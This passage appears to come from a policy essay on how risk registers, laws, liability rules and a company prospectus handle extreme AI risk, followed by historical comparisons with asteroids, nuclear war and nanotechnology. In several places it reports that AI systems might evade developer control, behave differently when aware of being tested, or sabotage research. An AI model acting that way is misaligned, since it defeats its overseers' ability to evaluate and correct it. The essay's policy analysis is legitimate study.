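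Covid-19 showed how badly planning around a single worst case can go wrong. UK officials had ranked a pandemic among the country's most serious risks, but they expected influenza. One peer recalled hearing that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later recommended that governments stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios. In June 2025 the UK government replied that it had extensively reformed its risk assessment but had to go further.

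The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still describes a method that excludes "highly unlikely extremes". But it also gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent, assuming that up to half the population falls ill. Officials are evidently willing to record an enormous disaster after living through one, but they cannot learn about human extinction this way because nobody would survive it.

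### Two years, five years and "chronic" risks

The likelihood of a disaster depends on how long a period is considered. The British register covers two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism, and five years for accidents and natural hazards. A disaster with a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year has a chance of about 0.2 percent over two years, 0.5 percent over five and 4.9 percent over fifty, which would score 1, 2 and 3 respectively. It isn't obvious which of the register's two periods would apply to an AI system that escaped control, because the result might look much like an attack even though nobody intended one.

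A risk register that covers a fixed period gives no weight to a danger that will arise only after the period ends. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), Lord Clement-Jones complained that British planners rarely looked more than two years ahead. He had joined the Lords committee on risk planning hoping to discuss extreme risks from technologies such as AI, and concluded that the system was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks. The cutoff matters less to people who expect superintelligence soon, since a five-year period starting now would include the end of the decade, which is the date in Jacob Coxon's warning.

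AI itself is not on the British risk grid. The UK government classes it as a "chronic" risk, which does its damage gradually, rather than an "acute" one, which needs an emergency response. Climate change and antimicrobial resistance are also classed as chronic. AI has an entry in the government's separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The *National Risk Register* (2025) explains that estimates of probability and impact work less well for lasting problems that affect whole systems.

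That is a reasonable argument, and it avoids rating AI on a scale that ends at five. But readers then can't compare AI with pandemics on the same page, as the 2023 extinction statement asked governments to do. Loss of control doesn't fit the chronic category well either, because although people might gradually hand over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back, a system might also escape human control in an afternoon.

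In February 2026 someone asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that AI was already in the analysis of chronic risks, and that the technology department's own AI risk register included such scenarios, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July, a week before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The accompanying guide still classes AI's evolving impact as chronic, though it requires departments to show how AI worsens sudden events such as cyberattacks.

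The British government has considered loss of control but put it in a specialist register, where it is less likely to compete with pandemics and power cuts for money and ministers' attention. Baumgartner and Jones would describe this as an issue that has stayed with specialists.

### Fifty-one deaths or eight billion

Laws on advanced AI usually need a threshold to specify which dangers trigger a duty. California's SB 53 applies to "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of several things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

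The statute therefore covers loss of control. But it puts an incident that would kill 51 people in the same category as one that would kill eight billion. The developer's duties are the same for both, and so is the maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation. A developer could comply with a safety framework that concentrated on accidents just above the threshold, which are much easier to study than extinction, and the definition would not prompt it to consider how much worse an incident could be.

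A low threshold has an advantage that advocates of direct warning should welcome, because it covers smaller accidents that may warn of larger ones. If California had set the threshold at a million deaths, developers could have ignored almost every event that regulators are likely to learn from. Legislators could better address the problem by keeping the low threshold and adding a higher one with stronger duties. For example, a credible risk of 50 deaths could require a report, while a credible risk of a million could require the company to stop until an outside body agreed that it was safe to continue. To write such a law, legislators would have to discuss the worst outcomes explicitly.

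### What the owners can lose

Company law can also leave out much of an extreme loss, because a firm can't pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the legal economist Steven Shavell, analysed people and firms that can cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose a firm has assets of $1 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, which it could prevent by spending $50 million. Society would gain from the spending, which avoids an expected loss of $100 million. But the firm can lose only its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million and it saves money by doing nothing. Limited liability also protects the shareholders, who generally can't lose more than they invested.

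The following hypothetical example applies this to an AI company worth $1 trillion that has a 10 percent chance of losing $2 billion, a 1 percent chance of losing $200 billion, and a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone. Each of the eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, although American regulators typically use more than $10 million. The scores come from the British bands.

| Outcome | Owners' expected loss | Society's expected loss | Likelihood × impact |
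|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion loss | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| $200 billion loss | $2 billion | $2 billion | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Everyone's death | $1 billion | $8 trillion | 1 × 5 = 5 |

For the owners, extinction is half as important as the $200 billion loss. For society, it is 4,000 times as important. The grid ranks it last, well behind a loss that the company could pay out of its profits. (The British government only plots the two scores, but many organisations multiply them as the table does. A probability of exactly 1 percent falls on the boundary between two bands, and the lower one would give the $200 billion loss a score of 10.)

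Changing the scale would correct the order. Each step multiplies the underlying figure, so adding the scores makes more sense than multiplying them. If the death of everyone had an impact score of 14, extinction would total 15, compared with 8 for the $2 billion loss.

For society, extinction would remain the largest of the three expected losses at any probability above about one in four million, so the result doesn't depend much on the 0.1 percent figure. This calculation won't persuade critics such as Müller and Spielkamp, who doubt that anyone can put a meaningful number on the probability. It shows only that someone who accepts a number, even a very small one, can't use the owners' losses as a guide to society's.

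The example also omits that the owners would die too. Directors have personal reasons to avoid extinction that are not in the company's accounts. Investors who hold shares in thousands of companies also have more to lose than the owner of one, since a catastrophe would wipe out their whole portfolio. Limited liability is therefore a better reason to expect gaps in a company's risk calculations than to think the people running it are indifferent to extinction.

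Insurance can partly solve Shavell's problem, because an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to charge careless companies more. But insurers limit how much they will pay. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while it faced lawsuits that could cost billions. An insurer doesn't pay for losses above its limit, so it has no more financial reason than the shareholders to care how far a disaster exceeds that limit.

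### When an average misleads

The example gives a single figure for each expected loss, as if someone knew the probabilities. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman explained why such averages can be misleading when extreme losses are not rare enough to offset their size.

Suppose that a $1 billion loss has a 1 percent chance of happening, and that each time the loss doubles, it becomes a quarter as likely. The $1 billion loss then adds $10 million to the expected loss, a $2 billion loss adds $5 million, a $4 billion loss adds $2.5 million, and so on. The total stays below $20 million however many larger losses an analyst includes, so ignoring the largest ones barely changes it.

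If the probability only halves each time the loss doubles, every doubling adds another $10 million. The total is $110 million if an analyst stops at losses of about $1 trillion, and $240 million if the analyst continues to about $8,000 trillion, the value of all human lives in the earlier example. Without a largest possible loss, the total would grow for ever. If the probability falls by less than half each time, most of the total comes from the largest losses. A company's accident records could look much the same in all three cases, because the losses that distinguish them are too rare to have happened.

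Weitzman argued that this problem is hard to escape when people have little experience of a danger. They are then unsure of the probabilities as well as the outcome, which makes extreme outcomes more likely than in a model that treats the probabilities as known. Under his assumptions, the expected loss had no upper limit, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

William Nordhaus, another economist who worked on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the probabilities and about how much people would sacrifice to avoid ruin. This is a good objection, because nobody gives up everything to remove a tiny risk. The number of people also limits how many lives can be lost. Weitzman accepted that some limit exists in practice, but the result then depends heavily on where the analyst sets it.

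Staff who give a board or ministry a single average for AI risk should also report how much of it comes from the worst outcomes, and how it would change if those outcomes were ten times more or less likely. If the average changes greatly, the decision-makers should know that they are relying on a judgement about the extremes. They can't tell this from the average alone, even if it includes extinction.

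### Official documents that name loss of control

The European code for general-purpose AI is the best evidence that an administrative document can keep an extreme outcome. Its signatories have to assess loss of control whether or not they believe in it. They also have to divide each major risk into tiers, based mainly on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and, if a model exceeds that level, take measures such as restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

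This avoids several of the problems above. The tiers don't depend on counting deaths, so a thousand deaths and a billion don't fall into the same top band. An assessor can also find that a model has become good at evading oversight without estimating the probability of extinction. But the developer chooses the tiers and the acceptable level of risk, subject to review by the EU's AI Office, and a company that thinks loss of control is very unlikely could set a lenient limit. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025.

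In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in his annual threat update that autonomous AI systems might evade human control in the future. He added, "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios." A House of Lords Library briefing on loss of control describes the speech, along with a study on preparing for such an incident that the government commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it, and that developers decide beforehand whom to alert and how to contain the system.

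RAND's approach suits a danger whose probability nobody can estimate well. A fire brigade can work out what a fire looks like and who will answer the telephone without forecasting the next fire. But such a plan assumes that people can still contain the system, so it covers the early stages of a loss of control much better than the outcome that advocates of direct warning fear most.

### "Existential risks" in a share prospectus

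Company filings seem even less likely to mention extinction. American securities law requires a company to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and its size relative to the company's activities. An unlikely catastrophe can therefore be material, but the test concerns what it would mean for the investor.

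Most large companies describe AI risks in ordinary commercial terms. The Conference Board, an American business research group, found in 2025 that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12 percent in 2023. Damage to reputation was the most common, mentioned by 38 percent of companies, while 20 percent mentioned cybersecurity. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) satirised the idea of disclosing much more extreme risks. It imagined an AI company's share sale with risk factors that mentioned a "Calamity Calibration Committee", which would assess the likelihood of the end of the world.

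Anthropic's real prospectus was not far behind. Reuters reported on a leaked draft later that month, and the company published the filing on 26 October. Both versions warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". News reports give different page counts partly because they describe different documents:

- **The leaked draft.** About 80 of the 261 pages in the main body covered risk factors, compared with 48 that described the business, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.
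- **The public filing.** Risk factors took up 93 of 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 of roughly 300.

On these figures, the section grew by about 13 pages but fell from 31 percent of the document to 28 percent. Earlier in the year, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus for risks, or about 14 percent. Page count is a poor measure of candour, because many of Anthropic's pages covered ordinary problems such as keeping staff and dealing with regulators. It is more significant that the lawyers kept the reference to existential risk when they revised the document.

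Anthropic also told investors in the filing that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. If the models misbehaved in that work, they could introduce flaws into future models or operate outside the company's control. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that new models might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate them. In the draft, Anthropic had admitted that models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. Together, these disclosures contain more information about loss of control than OpenAI's requests to Congress.

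But in the passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that AI "could" pose existential risks without appropriate safeguards. It did not say how likely it thought that outcome was, though Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The section as a whole describes events that could harm the company's reputation, business and finances, which are not the main reasons extinction would be bad.

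The filing acknowledges the gap that Shavell described. CBS News quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS that this was "not an ordinary technology risk" but a governance issue that could affect society. A document written for shareholders can reveal that the potential losses extend far beyond them without giving anyone else a say.

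Anthropic's legal form partly addresses this. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the "long-term benefit of humanity", as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. The directors can therefore give weight to deaths that would cost the shareholders nothing extra. However, under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance.

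The prospectus is weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes than it might appear, because a company can be sued for leaving a material risk out of a prospectus. Listing every danger is an easy way to guard against lawsuits, especially when the chief executive and several employees have already discussed the risk of extinction in public. After the direct warnings of September 2026, omitting that risk would have been more dangerous for the company than mentioning it. The warnings may therefore have helped to put extinction into a governance document, although Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and may have written the passage before they were made.

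### What a share price can show

We can't tell from the price in the share sale that followed whether investors took the warning seriously, because extinction would make every investment worthless. Suppose an investor believes there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone by 2035. If that happens, the investor loses everything, whether the money is in Anthropic, a supermarket or government bonds. The belief might be a reason to spend the money sooner, but it gives no financial reason to choose the supermarket over Anthropic. That investor could therefore pay the same price for the shares as one who dismissed the warning.

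A smaller disaster would hurt Anthropic more than a supermarket, because it could lead to lawsuits, a ban or a forced pause. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research said the more immediate question was whether "model misbehavior" would prevent AI companies from growing. Investors might have paid more without such risks. But the company also had huge losses and spending plans, so we can't tell from the price alone how much the risk factors mattered to them.

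There is no public evidence that the disclosure changed a decision by an investor, an insurer or Anthropic's board, perhaps partly because the prospectus added little to what people had heard in September. The disclosure may also take longer to have an effect. After an accident, for example, a court could use the filing to establish what the directors knew.

Disclosure would be more useful if it covered what the company intended to do about the risk. According to Hindustan Times, the leaked draft called safety work "resource-intensive" but did not say how much Anthropic spent on it. The company had separately reported that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. A regulator or a worried shareholder would learn more from a yearly figure for safety spending, a list of test results that would stop a release, and the names of the people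 with authority to stop it. Readers could then check the company's conduct against its warning, and Anthropic could include this information in its annual reports without estimating the probability of extinction.

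## Asteroid impacts, nuclear war and nanotechnology: dangers that fiction made familiar

Before advanced AI, officials had to decide what to do about asteroid impacts, nuclear war and runaway nanotechnology, which most people knew from novels and films. Advocates of the governance framing regard associations with fiction as a liability. If they are right, we would expect these dangers to have been taken seriously only after people separated them from the stories, and perhaps only after they also stopped talking about the worst outcome.

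### The giggle factor

Scientists warned about asteroids for decades before any government listened. Clark Chapman, an astronomer who took part in the later campaign, traces the warnings back to 1941 in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998). In the late 1960s an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how to stop an asteroid on a collision course, but nobody followed it up. Fiction writers took more interest, and in the 1970s impacts featured in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*, Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novel *Lucifer's Hammer* and the film *Meteor*.

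Better evidence came in 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid about six miles wide had caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. They had found unusually high levels of iridium, which is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, in a thin layer of clay at Gubbio in Italy that dates from the time of the extinction. By 1991 geologists had recognised the crater in Mexico, and people could no longer dismiss a species-killing impact as a plot device.

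Many scientists still did not want to discuss the danger of present-day impacts. In 1988 Chapman and David Morrison of NASA offered a paper on the subject to a conference about mass extinctions. The organisers rejected it at first, partly because they feared it would distort rational discussion of the dinosaurs, and then allowed a poster. A NASA workshop had also assessed the hazard in 1981 but never published its report. Chapman interviewed several of those involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work to finish it, though some people had suspected NASA of avoiding controversy.

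Politicians met more open ridicule, which people in the field called the "giggle factor". A 1994 book chapter, reproduced in Cosmic Tusk's *Random Tusks*, warned that anyone who asked governments for serious money would have to overcome it. When Vice President Dan Quayle told aerospace engineers he was concerned about impacts, columnists and humorists mocked him, though they did so on most subjects. Representative George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, opened a 1993 hearing by admitting that members new to the topic tended to be sceptical. He pointed out that no asteroid had killed any of their friends, relatives or constituents, according to Morrison (1999), in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*.

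Yet Brown's committee had already directed NASA in 1990, after lobbying by a professional society of aerospace engineers, to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect or destroy them. The committee reasoned that a large impact was extremely unlikely but would have extremely large consequences, so it was prudent to assess the threat. This is the argument from tail outcomes, and it got through a legislature despite the ridicule. Ridicule may have done more to limit later support. In testimony published by SpaceRef (2002), Morrison recalled that very few people outside the committee had backed the work in the early 1990s.

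### Counting craters

Morrison chaired the committee that studied how to find asteroids. Its 1992 report, NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, took its name from *Rendezvous with Rama*, in which humanity sets up a Spaceguard after an asteroid devastates northern Italy. Landis, Johnson and Fast note in *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that people now use the name loosely for all efforts to find such objects. The scientists badly needed officials to take them seriously, and there is no sign that borrowing a term from science fiction hurt them.

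The report proposed six new telescopes, which would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years they would find 90 percent of the asteroids wider than a kilometre that cross the Earth's orbit. One chapter, *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, put the chance that an impact would destroy crops worldwide during a person's lifetime at very roughly 1 in 10,000.

Chapman and Morrison then turned the danger into a number that officials could compare with other risks. They published it in *Nature* in 1994, and set out the reasoning with Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, in *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993). In simplified form, it goes as follows:

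1. Craters on the Moon's dark plains record about three billion years of impacts, which shows how often objects of each size arrive.
2. An object somewhat under two kilometres wide would throw enough dust into the stratosphere to ruin harvests around the world and kill at least a quarter of humanity. One arrives about every 500,000 years.
3. A person's yearly chance of dying this way is therefore at least 1/500,000 × 1/4, or 1 in 2 million. Over 70 years that comes to about 1 in 29,000.

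The figure in *Nature* was slightly higher, at about 1 in 20,000. At a congressional hearing, a member named Cook said this was the same as the chance of dying in a plane crash, according to notes on the testimony in *Asteroid impact study finds effects of collisions or explosions on smal asteroids*. Chapman gave Congress the comparison table in 1998, and the Southwest Research Institute, where he worked, has posted it. In the table, an American's chance of dying in an impact was three times the chance of dying in a tornado and 150 times the chance of dying from botulism.

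Almost all the deaths would come in a single event that may be hundreds of thousands of years away, but Chapman and Morrison reported the extreme outcomes separately from the average. They found that impacts just above the threshold for a global catastrophe probably carried about ten times the risk of all smaller impacts combined, and recommended looking for the largest objects first. A risk matrix with a top score of 5 would have led planners to focus on the small, frequent impacts. Chapman and Morrison also acknowledged that their estimate was uncertain, because the interval between catastrophes could be anywhere from 100,000 to several million years.

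Morrison and colleagues also did not base their case for searching the sky on extinction. They thought an impact that killed a quarter of humanity would not threaten the species. They mentioned larger impacts that could, but their recommendation did not depend on them. An adviser on AI could similarly describe extinction as the worst of a range of outcomes and base the request on a lesser catastrophe that more people find credible.

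The same paper includes an early test of the giggle factor. Slovic and a colleague had 200 students at the University of Oregon read seven pages of press coverage about impacts and rate 24 hazards. The students ranked asteroid impacts 14th for risk to the American public, above floods and air travel but below earthquakes and hurricanes. They gave modest support to a search and mostly opposed weapons in space. The sample was small and young, but the students didn't find the scientists ridiculous, which surprised Morrison and colleagues.

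The students had more trouble with time. When they read that scientists expected a civilisation-threatening impact every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years, 38 percent agreed that no such asteroid would appear for thousands of years, even though the chance of an impact is about the same every year. Morrison and colleagues had met scientists who made the same mistake.

### Bombs in space

The second NASA study, on stopping an asteroid, did much more damage to the subject's reputation. Its members met in 1992 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and the organisers kept reporters out. Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb and championed President Reagan's missile-defence programme, was a prominent participant.

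Many of those present wanted to adapt missile-defence technology to shoot down small objects. Chapman calls the analysis they relied on technically flawed, because such objects burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Teller proposed practising on a real asteroid with a nuclear bomb. The *Wall Street Journal* afterwards ran a headline telling readers to forget the peace dividend because the killer asteroids were coming. Critics suspected former cold warriors of wanting a new enemy and astronomers of wanting new telescopes. The astronomer Carl Sagan had a more serious worry, that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

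NASA sent Congress brief, watered-down accounts of both studies, printed very few copies and issued no press releases. It advertised $1.5 million for research to improve the searches but awarded less than $500,000. Chapman blames the giggle factor and the row over Teller, and adds that the responsible official preferred basic science and saw hazard work as competing with it.

The laughter was therefore partly a response to the remedy and to the people who stood to gain from it, so describing an asteroid impact differently would not have helped much. AI campaigners have faced the same kind of attack. RedState, for example, attacked the ban on superintelligence by asking who had paid its drafters.

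### A comet, a false alarm and two films

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left black marks as large as the Earth, which people could see through small telescopes. Before the last fragment hit, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous objects. A House committee wanted every object over a kilometre wide catalogued within ten years.

But spectacular events create only a brief opportunity for new policy. Shoemaker chaired the new study too, and was again overcommitted, so the report reached Congress about a year late, in August 1995. By then public interest had faded, a different party controlled Congress, and one of the subject's best advocates had left the committee staff. NASA advised against starting the survey because its budget was under pressure. Congress held no hearings on the report.

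The next burst of activity came in 1998, the year of *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, but the order of events makes it doubtful that the films caused it. NASA had begun to take the danger more seriously in 1997, and its strategic plan already included the goal of finding 90 percent of the kilometre-sized asteroids within ten years. On 11 March, astronomers announced a small chance that a mile-wide asteroid would hit the Earth in 2028, and they withdrew the warning a day later. The false alarm revived interest in Congress, which held a hearing in May, just before the films came out. Members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the hazard, and an official promised to meet the goal.

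The films probably helped a little. Chapman wrote that autumn that few people remained unaware of the threat, and that the films were beginning to force more serious consideration of it. He considered *Armageddon* "preposterous in almost every respect", but the films at least did not make officials stop listening. They also gave people a new reason for suspicion. One reporter became convinced that an astronomer had staged the March alarm to promote a film, much as some people in 2026 took Evan Hubinger's warning about extinction for marketing.

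### What happened to the worst case

NASA met its goal for kilometre-sized asteroids at the end of 2010, according to Landis and colleagues. It used refurbished telescopes because it never built the six new ones. In a 2005 law named after George Brown, Congress had set NASA the harder target of finding 90 percent of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA missed that target, and NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) put the share found at about 45 percent. NASA is building a space telescope to find the rest, and Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives a planned launch date of September 2027.

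NASA has had a Planetary Defense Coordination Office since 2016. The inspector general found that in May 2025 the office still had only one full-time civil servant, helped by one contractor. In September 2022 a NASA spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit, showing for the first time that people can do this. But the mission's leader, Nancy Chabot, said in early 2026 that nobody has a deflection system ready to use (Exame, *15 mil asteroides que podem destruir cidades não são monitorados, diz Nasa*, 2026).

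Funding for planetary defence remained scarce even after the ridicule had faded and the public supported the work. The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) notes that 60 percent of Americans in a 2023 poll wanted planetary defence to be a top priority for NASA, compared with 12 percent for sending people to the Moon. Planetary defence received less than 1 percent of NASA's budget in 2024.

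However, official reports have continued to include the worst outcome. *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society* (Chapman, 2003), a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes a possible "new Dark Age" and a billion or more deaths. *From Detection to Deflection* (House Subcommittee on Space & Aeronautics, 2025), the briefing for a congressional hearing, still begins its list of dangers with objects that could have global effects. By its estimate, there are up to 1,000 of these, and astronomers have found about 95 percent. Officials now worry more about asteroids that could destroy a city or a region because astronomers have found most of the larger ones and none of those is on course to hit the Earth.

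Officials also agreed in advance on when to act. When the estimated chance of a collision with the asteroid YR4 rose above 1 percent, formal notices automatically went to other American agencies and to international groups of astronomers and space agencies. Astronomers later ruled out the asteroid as a danger. Because the threshold was already set, nobody had to decide during the alarm whether the danger sounded too much like a film to take seriously. AI policy mostly lacks such triggers, although the tiers in the European code come close.

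Asteroids differ from AI in two ways that weaken the comparison. First, nobody makes asteroids, so no company loses money when an astronomer finds one and no country falls behind a rival by searching for them. The search was also cheap, whereas restraining AI could cost trillions of dollars. Second, astronomers can measure the danger. They can count asteroids, study the Moon's record of past impacts and use orbits to make predictions decades ahead, and an asteroid does not behave differently when watched, as an AI system might. Critics such as Müller and Spielkamp, who call any probability of extinction from AI a personal judgement, could therefore accept Chapman and Morrison's whole calculation without changing their minds about AI. The asteroid case shows that officials will listen to warnings about a danger they know from films if someone can measure it, but it is much weaker evidence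 that they will listen when the danger can't be measured.

### A film for the president

The nuclear films raise the opposite possibility, that fiction can draw attention to a danger when reports and experts could not. On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence. About 100 million Americans watched it, according to the notes to Reagan's diary entry for that day.

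Reagan had seen the film at Camp David six weeks earlier. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led Reagan to starkly reverse his rhetoric and policy. The film's director, Meyer, goes further in *Twelve Words That Changed My Life*. He says that Reagan came to power believing that a nuclear war could be won, and credits the film with changing his mind and so with the missile treaty he later signed with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

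The rest of the diary entry doesn't support Meyer's version. Reagan wrote that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. That was already his policy, and according to Gizmodo, the entry suggests he thought the film vindicated it. He had already said in a radio address in April 1982, eighteen months before he saw the film, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

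Craig's more modest claim is plausible but hard to test, because much else happened that autumn. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet commanders, and Reagan attended a briefing on America's plans for nuclear war. The missile treaty came four years later, after Gorbachev had taken power and a summit in Iceland had ended without agreement. Although Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film upset him, it is poor evidence that the film changed what he did.

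Its effect on the public is no clearer. Meyer recalls reporters telling him that their survey found viewers had not changed their minds about whether a nuclear war was winnable, perhaps because most already thought it wasn't. A survey about beliefs also would not show whether the issue had become more important to them. The administration evidently thought the broadcast might matter, since Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight afterwards to defend its policy.

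Officials acknowledged the worst possible outcome of nuclear war. In a joint statement in 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won. The same year, the Pentagon told Congress that smoke from burning cities might severely cool the climate, which scientists called nuclear winter, but it treated this as another argument for deterrence and missile defence. As with Vance and Frankenstein, officials accepted a frightening description and proposed their own remedy.

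### The question about *WarGames*

The film *WarGames* has a better claim to have changed policy. In it, a teenager looking for games dials into a military computer that runs simulations of nuclear war, and nearly starts a real one. Reagan watched it in June 1983, on the weekend it opened. A few days later, he asked his senior national security officials how realistic the hacking was. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff looked into it and replied, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think," as The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* recounts.

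In *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the path from that question to a directive on computer security that Reagan signed in September 1984. The directive gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, a large role in protecting government computers. Congress disliked having a spy agency oversee civilian systems and cut back that role in 1987. The film also influenced legislators. A House committee's 1984 report on the first federal law against computer crime described *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a personal computer could dial into other machines.

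This is the best evidence in any of the three cases that fiction can be an asset, because it links a film to a president's question, an expert's answer and a directive within fifteen months. But the answer was ready because specialists had understood the problem for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that networked computers would be vulnerable, and he advised the film's writers. As Kingdon's theory would suggest, the film drew attention to a problem that experts already knew how to describe.

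Real hackers also helped. That summer the FBI caught a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at Los Alamos, and one of them testified to Congress in September. A vivid story and a real incident came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed, as with the break-in and the resignation of 2026.

The film's larger theme is the danger of letting a computer decide when to launch missiles, but the directive and the law dealt with intruders and stolen information, which security agencies and prosecutors knew how to handle. An official who watches a film about AI takeover might similarly conclude that computers need better passwords, which would be useful but would not address most of the danger the film depicts.

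Critics also used science fiction to mock Reagan's missile-defence plan, calling it "Star Wars" almost as soon as he announced it in March 1983. The name lasted, but Congress still gave the programme billions of dollars. The president's support evidently outweighed the ridicule, whereas a vice president's support did not in the case of asteroids.

The comparison between nuclear weapons and advanced AI is limited because nuclear weapons had already been shown to work. Before *The Day After* was broadcast, the United States had used two in war, in 1945, and governments had tested hundreds more. The film only had to make a known danger feel real. A drama about AI takeover also has to convince people that the danger is possible. Reagan could ask a general whether the hacking in *WarGames* was realistic and get an answer that other experts could check. If a prime minister asked today whether *The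 Terminator* was realistic, experts would confidently dismiss the robots but disagree about the rest of the scenario.

### Grey goo

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, is a closer comparison to AI. Its dangers came from human inventions, its researchers wanted public money, and no disaster had yet occurred.

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea of nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build almost anything by precisely joining molecules. Some could also copy themselves. If a machine and each of its copies took 1,000 seconds to make another, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, to more than 68 billion. With enough material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous replicators might escape and reduce all life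 to dust, a scenario that he and others called "grey goo".

Nanotechnology's best-known promoter was therefore also the source of its horror story. In January 2000, President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative to fund research. That April, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that people should give up some lines of research because self-replicating technology was too dangerous. Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* (2002) then introduced the public to a predatory swarm of tiny machines.

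Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon and had lobbied for the initiative, set out to show that assemblers were impossible. He and Drexler argued the point in four letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003:

- **Smalley's objection.** To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to hold many atoms at once. Its "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go.
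- **Drexler's reply.** He had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside living cells, already carry out precise chemistry without them.
- **Smalley's answer.** Enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials that Drexler hoped to make. Without something like an enzyme, pushing two molecules together will not usually produce the intended reaction.
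- **Drexler's answer.** His machines would work more like a factory than a cell, with mechanical devices that bring reactive molecules together in the right positions.

Smalley's letter made a claim about chemistry and also complained about publicity. He ended by accusing Drexler and his followers of having "scared our children", and promised that no such monster as the self-replicating nanobot would exist.

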